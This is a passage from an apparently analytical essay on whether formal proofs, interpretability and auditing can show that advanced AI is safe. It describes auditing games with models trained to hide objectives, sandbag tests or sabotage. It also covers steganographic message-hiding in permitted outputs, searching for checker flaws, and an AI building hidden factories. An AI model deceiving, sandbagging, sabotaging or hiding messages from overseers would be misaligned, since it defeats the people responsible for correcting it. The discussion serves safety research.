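| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The shim layer is unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network. Verdi's shim layer worked only if the operating system delivered each client request in one piece, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Chapar's shim layer accepted duplicates of old messages, which could overwrite newer data. Two faults in IronFleet's tools could make them approve incorrect programs. Most of these faults were in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the proof.

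Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but they suggest that proofs work where engineers apply them. An attacker, however, would look for flaws at the boundaries of what the proofs cover.

Later cases are similar, except that some of the errors were in the proofs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose developer advertised formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher used an AI agent to attack a data-compression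 library that other AI agents had written and proved correct with Lean, a system for formal proof. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the proved code, but it had found one in the software that runs every Lean program and a way to crash the library's archive-reading code, which had no proof.

Specifications may be the hardest part to get right, because proving that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification describes what people wanted. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, includes an audit of its 43 tasks, which found 38 defective specifications in 9 of them. Some were impossible for any program to satisfy, and others were false of the program they described.

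Even the small checker that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on can be wrong. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 both Lean's checker and an independent one accepted a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers fixed the fault within days of its discovery. A deceptive model can search for such flaws, though it cannot persuade a checker. Engineers can make this harder by running several checkers and treating any disagreement as a failure. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that building two checkers for each kind of proof exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that the two may still share mistakes in their specifications or in the code that reads the proof.

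A regulator who relied on the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore need a bound that includes not just the chance that the world model is wrong, but also the chance that the specification, the checker or the shim layer is wrong. Reliable figures for these additional chances would have to come from records of failures, as they do for aircraft parts.

### What Omohundro and Ammann reply

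Omohundro answered Dickson online and agreed with most of his specific comments, but disagrees about what follows from them. He expects far more dangerous adversaries within a decade and far better automated provers, so he thinks the past unpopularity of formal methods is a poor guide to their future. He also rejects the claim that science lacks complete rules. In his view, known physics already describes everything in ordinary experience, and engineers have working models of fluids, materials and circuits that rest on it. Another participant replied that nobody can derive even the freezing of water from fundamental physics without repeatedly consulting experiments. Both could be right, because the known laws could be complete but of little use to a verifier that cannot calculate their consequences.

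Omohundro's more important reply is that he wants to prove that software has no security holes, that hardware does not leak secrets, and that nobody can run powerful chips without permission, rather than that a neural network will behave well. An untrusted AI could propose designs, and trusted systems would use only those that came with a valid proof. This approach avoids a problem that another reader raised. It may be possible to prove that a program resists attack, but proving that it cannot harm any other program would require describing every flaw in every other program, including undiscovered ones. If owners verify their own programs instead, each has to describe only one system.

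On this view, the proofs cover the things an AI might attack. If such proofs were a condition for release, governments would keep the ban until critical systems could withstand a hostile AI. A critic pointed out that such an AI might build its own hidden factories and never need the protected systems. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge" and said the greatest risk would come before all AI ran on proven infrastructure.

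Ammann defends proofs about the physical world, as long as the models are conservative. A conservative model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be right without anyone knowing the actual temperature. This answers much of Dickson's point about starting conditions, because the reservoir's certificate needs an upper limit on the rain, not a forecast. Conservative models can also leave out detail. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, where the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model. The engineers represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, though nobody had proved how large the error could be.

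She also relies on the framework's monitor, which would detect the storm because the level rises by 12 in an hour with the gate closed and the model allows no more than 5. But the alarm is useful only if the operators can switch to something safer, and the reservoir's only gate is already opening. A spillway that could release another 6 units an hour would bring the total release to 14, and the level would fall. Without one, the operators would know that their certificate no longer applied but could do little except warn people downstream. An AI system's backup must likewise be able to undo whatever the AI has started.

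In one design, the proof relies on a backup controller. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, cautious one stands by. Engineers have to prove only that the advanced controller's next few steps will keep the system in states from which the cautious controller can recover it, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. The system checks this repeatedly and hands over to the cautious controller when the check fails. Short guarantees can therefore add up to a long one, which weakens Dickson's complaint that proofs will cover only short periods.

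A capable AI could also hide a message in an answer that meets the specification. If 1,024 designs are all acceptable, its choice among them can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by giving the answer or declining to give it.

Ammann thinks the approach suits subjects that science understands well and where chaotic effects do not dominate, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development. She does not recommend it for problems that depend on what particular people will do, or for chatbots, because she thinks nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. Many narrow applications could together cover a wide area. She also limits the approach to AI that could help criminals cause large-scale harm but cannot yet discover and exploit new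 physical principles by computation alone. A system that outperformed all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks would probably exceed that limit. Her defence therefore supports proof as a condition for releasing some dangerous systems, but gives little support to proof as the condition for ending a ban on superintelligence.

One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that the AI she has in mind may be able to exploit human psychology, and asked how anyone would build a conservative model of that. She also asked what fraction of valuable work would remain if such AI were confined to tasks with provable and unique solutions. Another reader called it "risible" to claim that models could be both conservative and informative, and thought that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second reader is mistaken about monitoring, because the guarantee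 depends on the model and a monitor tests whether the model still holds. The doubt about informative models is harder to dismiss. A reservoir model that allowed any amount of rain would be true, but no controller could be proved safe under it.

### Rice's theorem

The theoretical objection starts from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as never sending a forbidden command, rather than properties of its code, such as having fewer than 100 lines. For any behavioral property that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

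The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when it runs on w. Suppose that somebody had a verifier that could always tell whether a program ever sends the forbidden command. Given any M and w, one could write a new program N with these instructions:

1. Simulate M running on w.
2. If the simulation stops, send the forbidden command.

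N is safe exactly when M never stops on w. The verifier could therefore determine, for every M and w, whether M stops on w. Turing showed that no program can do this, so the verifier cannot exist.

The theorem does not rule out a verifier that can return "don't know" as well as yes or no. A release condition can treat "don't know" as a refusal, though it will then block some programs that have the required property.

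### Panigrahy and Sharan on safety, trust and generality

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a conflict between three goals. They consider systems that may either answer a question or decline, and they define the goals strictly:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim.
- A system is trusted if people accept the assumption that it is safe.
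- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can be all three. To see why, call the system A, and suppose for simplicity that it always replies and gives the same reply to the same question. Let G be a program that asks A whether G always stops. If A answers yes, G runs forever. If A gives any other reply, G stops at once.

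If A replied that G always stops, the reply would be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning as a short proof that G stops. A can never state this conclusion itself, because doing so would make it false. A therefore fails on a problem that a human can solve, so it does not count as an AGI. The full proof drops the two simplifying assumptions. The researchers prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of definite answers.

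The easiest assumption to reject is the definition of AGI, which disqualifies a system for a single failure. An AI that could do everything humans can, except answer trick questions about its own replies, would have nearly all the benefits and dangers that people associate with AGI. Another AI could easily answer the question about G. A defender can also object that safety here means never making a false claim, whereas a ban on advanced AI is meant to prevent harm. A proof that an AI cannot log in to a power station without credentials does not depend on how the AI answers the question about G. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that all three goals may be compatible under looser definitions.

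The theorem also applies however people come to trust the system, whether through proofs, tests, interpretability or a combination of these. So it counts no more against formal verification than against other grounds for trust.

### Gumbau Mezquita on systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the stronger claim that the conflict between generality and certified safety is structural, so better engineering could not remove it. The paper treats an AI as a program and a safety property as a set of permitted behaviours, as in Rice's theorem. It treats an AGI as a system that can express any computation and modify itself without restriction. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if it works in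 a reasonable time.

His theorem about fixed systems is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. When the range of inputs is unlimited, he uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's result that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. For finite computers, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list every logical statement that holds in all finite structures. A verifier that had to certify safety on every possible finite computer would therefore also fail. He concedes that anyone could in principle check one particular finite computer by going through all its states.

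As with Rice's theorem, a defender can give up completeness and accept some false holds. Trakhtenbrot's theorem still allows many individual proofs. For example, a programmer can prove with one argument that a sorting program works for lists of any length, which covers infinitely many finite cases. The theorem rules out only a method that would find such an argument for every true statement.

The second theorem covers systems that change themselves. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its successor. The theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never produces any output is unsafe, as is its successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because keeping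 the same safety status under the rule is a property of a program's behaviour, and the assumptions ensure that some programs have it and others lack it.

From this he concludes that nobody can determine in advance whether the next version of a system known to be safe will also be safe, unless the system has stopped changing. This does not follow, because the theorem is about all programs, including those whose present safety nobody knows. In his own example, the property is that a program gives an output for every input, and the rule removes every output except the one for input 0. No program with the property keeps it, so anyone who knows that a program has it now also knows that the next version will not. The conclusion does hold for some other rules, so a weaker version of his claim may survive. Suppose the property is that a system answers question 0, and the rule replaces that answer,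 read as the number of another question, with the system's answer to that question. No algorithm can then tell in general whether a system that answers question 0 will still answer it.

Defenders can also restrict how the system changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem does not apply if the AI may make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this would limit its capacity for self-improvement. His rule must also depend only on what a program does, but an AI that edits its own weights will change in ways that depend on the weights themselves.

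He considers handing the problem to other AI systems, but argues that a supervisor able to verify an AGI would have to be an AGI itself, with the same problem. This is a serious difficulty for plans in which AI systems judge one another, but less serious for proof, because a checker can be much simpler than the AI it examines. In another theorem, he takes any verifier that checks behaviour on a limited set of inputs and never rejects correct behaviour, and constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is an argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to the reservoir's certificate, which covers every permitted pattern of rain without trying any of them.

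### Choosing a program that comes with a proof

Rice's theorem concerns deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe. A builder has the easier task of finding one program that does the job and one proof that it meets the specification. Omohundro replied this way when critics raised the halting problem, since he plans to design systems so that people can verify them.

A small program shows the difference and the drawback. It takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Every number anyone has tried reaches 1, but there is no accepted proof that all numbers do. Adding a counter that ends the program after 100 steps makes it easy to prove that the program always stops. But the number 27 needs 111 steps, so the new program stops before reaching 1, although the original would have finished.

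Safety measures for AI restrict generality in similar ways. According to Gumbau Mezquita, a monitor that uses a simple logical language rules out any choice the language cannot express. An AI that must attach a proof to every action cannot take a safe action whose proof is too long. It loses time if it must wait for a new certificate after each change to itself. Limiting how far ahead it plans makes its decisions easier to check but prevents it from considering later consequences. How much capability these restrictions would remove overall is an open question that the theorems do not settle.

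Hatfield-Dodds expects the loss in performance to be large. He welcomes verified software written with AI but does not think it will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so he expects people to go on wanting systems without proofs. The loss may be smaller if Tegmark is right in conjecturing that more intelligent networks can turn more of their knowledge into code. Under a ban on unverified systems, a verified system would need only to be useful enough that governments and companies did not feel driven to break the ban. It would not have to outperform unverified systems, because nobody could legally run them.

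Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people could safely keep AI as a mere tool. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop which action would be best and having it write each answer as commands for a robot. A harness could block any command that lacks a proof, but only if the robot's owner had installed it.

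## Whether interpretability can show that a danger is absent

An authority that ends a ban on advanced AI needs evidence that a model is free of dangers such as hidden aims or abilities it concealed during testing. Unlike a proof, a search inside a model covers only what the searcher has examined and understood. Researchers have used interpretability to find hidden aims that other researchers had planted, but it is much less clear how anyone could use it to show that a model has none.

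### Why a clean search proves little

One confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a hidden aim. If an examiner finds a feature that becomes active whenever the model works against its user, and switching that feature off stops the behaviour, the examiner can report the danger without understanding the rest of the network. To report that the model has no hidden aim, the examiner must account for the whole network, including features that nobody has labelled.

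A partial explanation always leaves a remainder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the method that puts activations into words and then rebuilds them from the description. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation),

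which is 1 for perfect rebuilding and 0 for a method that always guesses the mean. Their descriptions reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation remained unexplained. The remainder may contain nothing of interest. But a hidden aim that affected the activations only slightly, or only on rare inputs, would barely lower the score, so even a score of 0.99 would not rule it out.

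Auditors also don't know when to stop searching a model for faults. Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate catches, and auditors could do the same. If one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 8 faults are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one should remain. This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find, but in auditing experiments some planted faults turn up in nearly every search and others in almost none. The estimate also leaves out any fault that neither team's methods can detect.

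### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda's doubts about highly reliable safeguards rest partly on errors in the methods. Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly and miss some features, and researchers can misread the features they find. Descriptions of activations in words have similar faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs sometimes include false claims about the text the model was reading. If the model was reading about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for neighbouring words.

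*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the method can detect such errors. The researchers took accurate descriptions, changed one claim in each to make it false, and had a scoring model match each description to its activations among 40 candidates. It succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9 per cent with the falsified ones, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. Falsifying a claim increased the rebuilding error, measured as an angle, by only 0.06 degrees, while substituting the description of a different activation increased it by almost 24 degrees. Low rebuilding error therefore shows that a description fits its activations in general, but gives almost no information about whether any single claim in it is true. A release decision may depend on a single claim, such as the claim that the model does not think it is being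 tested.

Nanda also objects that nobody has a ground truth, meaning an independent record of what a network is doing, so researchers must judge their methods indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when looking for cases where a model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They could not check individual results, because a model's beliefs are unobservable, so they checked whether the signal appeared where they expected it. According to Noqta (2026), a secondary account of the work, the signal appeared in about 26 per cent of prompts from a coding benchmark. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a figure below 1 per cent for real conversations. The gap is good evidence that the method detects something related to testing, but it does not establish that 26 per cent is the right figure or how many cases the method missed.

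Other work on the same technique shows the effect of lacking a ground truth. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls descriptions "plausible" rather than "true" because the descriptions cannot be checked against the underlying computation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built auditing tasks, such as spotting when a model has silently made something up. Performance on every task improved early in training, but longer training made it worse on some, so developers who trained the tool for longer could end up with a worse auditor.

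Even a perfect method would leave open how much of a model one has to understand. Nanda asks whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent would be enough. If a small model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei thinks it may, understanding 99.99 per cent of them would leave 100,000 unexamined. Nanda suspects that models combine a clean, interpretable structure with a long tail of special rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but cannot be sure. Capable models may also become harder to interpret, or training may make them so. Nanda is therefore more hopeful that interpretability can show a danger is present than that failing to find one will be strong evidence of its absence.

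### Replies to Nanda

One reader of Nanda's argument suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. This resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with code. Nanda answered that the reader's proposal might work under a stricter definition of understanding than researchers now use. A feature's exact numerical strength could carry information missing from its label, and parts that make sense individually might combine in unexpected ways. His main doubt was whether anyone could reach 99.9 per cent.

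Another reader wanted only to know whether deception was high and rising from one model to the next, or low and falling. He thought a nearly aligned model would help its developers align its successor, so knowing the direction of change matters more than finding every instance of deception. A trend is easier to measure than absence, but the measured trend is reliable only if the method misses about the same share of deception in each model. If that share grows, measured deception could fall while actual deception rises.

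Supporters of interpretability can also point out that behavioural tests cannot show that a danger is absent either. Nanda agrees, and complains that people apply this standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability. The comparison is no reason to abandon interpretability, but it also does not justify ending a ban after a clean scan when a clean test record would not be enough.

Combining the two kinds of evidence helps if they fail in different cases, which is Nanda's reason for including interpretability in a portfolio. Researchers can measure whether the failures differ, but only on models whose faults they already know.

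### The search for a planted objective

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers plant faults in models because in naturally occurring cases they often do not know the truth and struggle to separate one cause from another. In an "auditing game", one group trains a fault into a model and another group, which does not know what the fault is, tries to find it.

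In an influential game from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, a hidden objective and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model pursues high scores from its training process without doing what its developers want. It led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched the model found the objective. This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. If each team had an even chance, three or more of the four would still succeed 31 per cent of the time.

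People cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could repeat it, and reported the results in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. An agent that could converse with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to stick to its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability and the training-data search were both key to success. The rates may be lower for other models, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

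Ten independent runs, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time. Somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among the ten reports. The organisers of a game can confirm it, but in an audit of a new model, a correct report would look much like a mistaken one until someone tested it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave agents written descriptions of the same model's activations. These agents found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents without the descriptions, and could do so without its training data, which would help an outside inspector if a company refused to share that data. Noqta gives the success rates as 12 to 15 per cent, against less than 3 per cent for the alternatives. This is an impressive improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs on a model known to have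 a hidden objective. An authority would therefore learn very little if such an agent found nothing in another model.

### Tests on many models

Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, 35.5 per cent of runs succeeded. The best additional tool had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without using the target's internal numbers.

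Tools that read or changed the activations did less well. On a group of models that were relatively easy to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the hardest group, they lowered it by 3.8 percentage points. The groups covered the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models.

The results for particular behaviours show how far the tools' failures differ:

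| Planted behaviour | Tool added to conversation | Success without the tool | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding information that might harm animals | Summaries of automated test conversations | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | Summaries of automated test conversations | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | Sparse autoencoder | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
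| Scepticism about AI regulation | Descriptions of activations | 1 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | Varied passages from another model | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The tools fail on different behaviours, which supports using several of them. But an extra tool can make an auditor worse. Investigators with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as investigators without them, and followed false leads from the summaries. In another case, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for programming problems in a model that had learned to cheat on them, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

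The investigator always submitted ten guesses, so it could never report that a model had no fault. The experiment therefore measures how often auditors find a fault, but not how often they would report one in a harmless model.

### Games with harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models. Three were harmless, and two sandbagged, meaning that they concealed their abilities during tests. Another team had 160 hours of staff time to identify the sandbaggers, and it read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes for deception. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that the only model fit to deploy was one of the sandbaggers, so release decisions based on its findings would have been wrong for four of the five models.

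The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, and using them would have led to somewhat better answers. But harmless oddities in the models also triggered them, and the team largely ignored the probes because it had no good way to check their accuracy.

The searchers then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test could restore a sandbagger's full performance on it. The team used this method to catch the sandbagger it had wanted to deploy and to clear one harmless model. But it reversed its correct judgement of the other sandbagger after running out of time to try the method on the relevant test. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly. The training sometimes improved harmless models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, including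 five from a trial round, and one team of searchers cannot support a statistical guarantee.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic that ended better. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, using only behavioural evidence. The agent alone had identified one of the three saboteurs. The result supports the company's claim that it would notice a model that sabotaged it openly but, as the researchers acknowledge, gives little support to the claim that it would notice one trying not to be caught.

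### What planted faults can show

Auditors caught all three of Anthropic's saboteurs, which had no training in concealment, but only one of the two sandbaggers at each stage of the AI Security Institute's game. Any estimate of a method's reliability therefore depends heavily on which faults researchers chose to plant, and planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each made by training one of seven original models further on a narrow subject. The extra training left traces that let an AI agent work out the subject by comparing activations before and after. A fault that developed gradually over months of general training might leave no such concentrated trace, and an examiner might have no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

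Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models learned to underperform directly, without having to reason about it. A model that arrived at sandbagging by its own reasoning might reveal its plan in what it wrote, but it might also adapt to attempts to expose it. The success rate on planted faults could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many differently trained models, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future dangerous model.

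Games are more useful for ruling methods out. If a tool repeatedly misses known faults of several kinds, an authority has no good reason to trust it when it finds nothing. A tool that does well has passed a necessary test, but only for faults that someone thought of planting. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which searches a model widely for worrying behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and the researchers knew there were 10 only because they had planted them. With a real model they still have to ask, as they do in their report, "Did our audit catch everything?"

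Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet validate a deception detector, because researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned a habit without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model that gives wrong answers whenever it sees a certain phrase may be reacting to the phrase without trying to mislead anyone.

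Researchers often prompt models to deceive by putting them in invented scenarios. In one, the model is a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered with stage directions, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to have written prompts of this kind, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A detector that did not flag the secret agent's answer might have missed a lie or correctly classified the answer as fiction. Detectors that only ask a model questions have the same problems. Smith and colleagues still consider planted faults a promising way to study deception, but think they largely fail to solve the problem of establishing a model's beliefs and motives.

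### Average-case and worst-case evidence

Almost all of this evidence is average-case evidence, which describes how a model or a method performs over some collection of inputs. Worst-case evidence describes the most harmful thing the model would do on any input. Let P(x) be the frequency of input x, and let h(x) be 1 if the model does serious harm on that input and 0 otherwise. Then

average-case harm = Σ P(x) h(x), and worst-case harm = max h(x).

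If a model causes harm on one input in ten million, an auditor who checks 100,000 ordinary inputs has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model is then released and handles a billion requests a day, it will cause harm about 100 times a day. The low frequency offers no protection against someone who wants to cause the harm and knows which input produces it.

Averages can hide a danger even when the auditor already has the evidence. In the game at Anthropic, the two saboteurs that the agent failed to identify scored no higher for misbehaviour, on average, than the harmless models. Individual transcripts showed clear sabotage, but the agent's summary of thousands of conversations left these out. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

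Interpretability could in principle do better, because the mechanism for a harmful act must be somewhere in the weights even if no test has triggered it. In practice, most methods read activations, which depend on the inputs the researchers choose. The sparse autoencoder in *AuditBench* used activations from 50 general prompts, so it could not reveal a feature that none of those prompts activated. Hubinger sees the same weakness in causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by swapping internal values that the explanation treats as interchangeable and measuring how much the network's performance drops on a set of inputs. He thinks using all of the training data would help a great deal, but the result would still be an average, and a dangerous input may not resemble anything in that data.

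An explanation would have to hold for every possible input to give worst-case evidence, which would make it close to a proof about the network itself. Without such an explanation, a developer can monitor activations while the model is in use, so that examiners do not need to think of the dangerous input beforehand. The monitor has to detect the danger before the model causes irreversible harm.

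## How far formal verification has scaled

Some researchers try to prove properties of neural networks, while others prove properties of ordinary software or theorems in mathematics. By late 2026, AI was writing very long proofs in software and mathematics, but proofs about neural networks still covered simple properties of networks far smaller than a leading language model.

### What verifiers prove about a network

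The usual property is local robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the answer. Let f_k(x) be the score that an image classifier gives to label k for the image x. Let x₀ be a particular image and c its correct label. The network is robust within a distance ε of x₀ if

f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every other label k and every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

In one common test, each image consists of 3,072 numbers and ε is 1/255, so each number may move up or down by up to one step on its usual scale. Even counting only whole steps, this allows up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

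Most verifiers check all of these images at once by bound propagation. They start from the range of each input and calculate the range of each unit, layer by layer, to the output. If the calculated lower bound on f_c(x) − f_k(x) is above zero for every other label k, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the values the network can reach.

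A small example shows where the extra width comes from. Suppose that one stage of a network takes a number x, calculates s = max(0, x) and t = max(0, −x), and outputs

y = 2(s + t) − 1.

Suppose one stage of a network takes an input x between −1 and 1, computes s = max(x, 0) and t = max(−x, 0), and outputs y = 2(s + t) − 1. Since s + t is the absolute value of x, y also lies between −1 and 1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each value does not account for the fact that s and t can't both be positive, so it calculates an upper limit of 3 for y. If y then enters an identical second stage, the limit rises to 7, and after n stages it is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. After ten stages the limit is 2,047, although the true output never exceeds 1.

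Better verifiers use straight-line limits that depend on x. Here s is at most (x + 1)/2 and t is at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, so y is at most 1 and the error disappears. In most networks, though, some slack builds up with depth, because a straight line cannot follow a bend exactly (at x = 0 the limit on s is 1/2, but s is 0) and each layer's limits depend on those in the layers before it.

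A verifier can tighten its limits by splitting the problem into two cases, one where a unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. Within each case, that unit behaves like a straight line. "Branch and bound" repeats this wherever the limits are too loose, and drops a case as soon as the limits prove the property for it. The number of cases can double with every split, so splitting 30 units can produce more than a billion. Deep networks have many such units and looser limits, so the verifier can drop fewer cases early.

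### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that 11 teams entered 13 tools. The organisers ran each tool on a single rented machine, often with a minute or two per question. A tool scored points for proving a property or for finding an input that breaks it.

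The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line limits with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The questions show better than the score how far the field has come:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label |
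| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice to turn obeys a given rule |
| Image classifiers built as transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a shift of 1/255 in every number |
| Image classifiers with up to 21 main layers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label survives a small shift in every number |
| Generator of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The car in the image is at the requested distance |
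| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label survives changes to one pixel value, several or all |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. The road-image generator is large, but only five numbers vary. The two transformers are tiny, yet their designers had to cut the number of layers to two or three and replace one standard component to make verification feasible. The resulting models label only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Leading language models are also transformers, and one with a trillion weights would be about 13 million times as large as the bigger of these two.

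Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers so that verifiers could handle them. One labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, but the winning verifier could prove for only 66.0 per cent that the label was right and would stay the same under pixel shifts of up to 2/255. A similar network labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove the labels right and stable under shifts of up to 8/255 for 35.5 per cent. Even with 1,000 seconds for each question, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000.

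The sentence classifier is the entry closest to a chatbot. It can, for example, recognise when somebody asks whether they are talking to a machine, and its designers suggest placing such filters in front of larger models. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers. If that model encodes an unusual phrasing incorrectly, the proof does not apply.

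Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The next year's competition had 11 teams and 30 sets, but the largest network has not grown since VGGNet16 entered the competition in 2022. The limits on time and hardware partly explain this, and a laboratory with thousands of chips could attempt more, but more chips help little if the number of cases doubles with each split.

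Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. Most of these tools do not yet produce a proof that a small separate program can check, as Lean does, and the organisers call this a long-term goal. Until the tools do this, a regulator would have to trust the verifier itself.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

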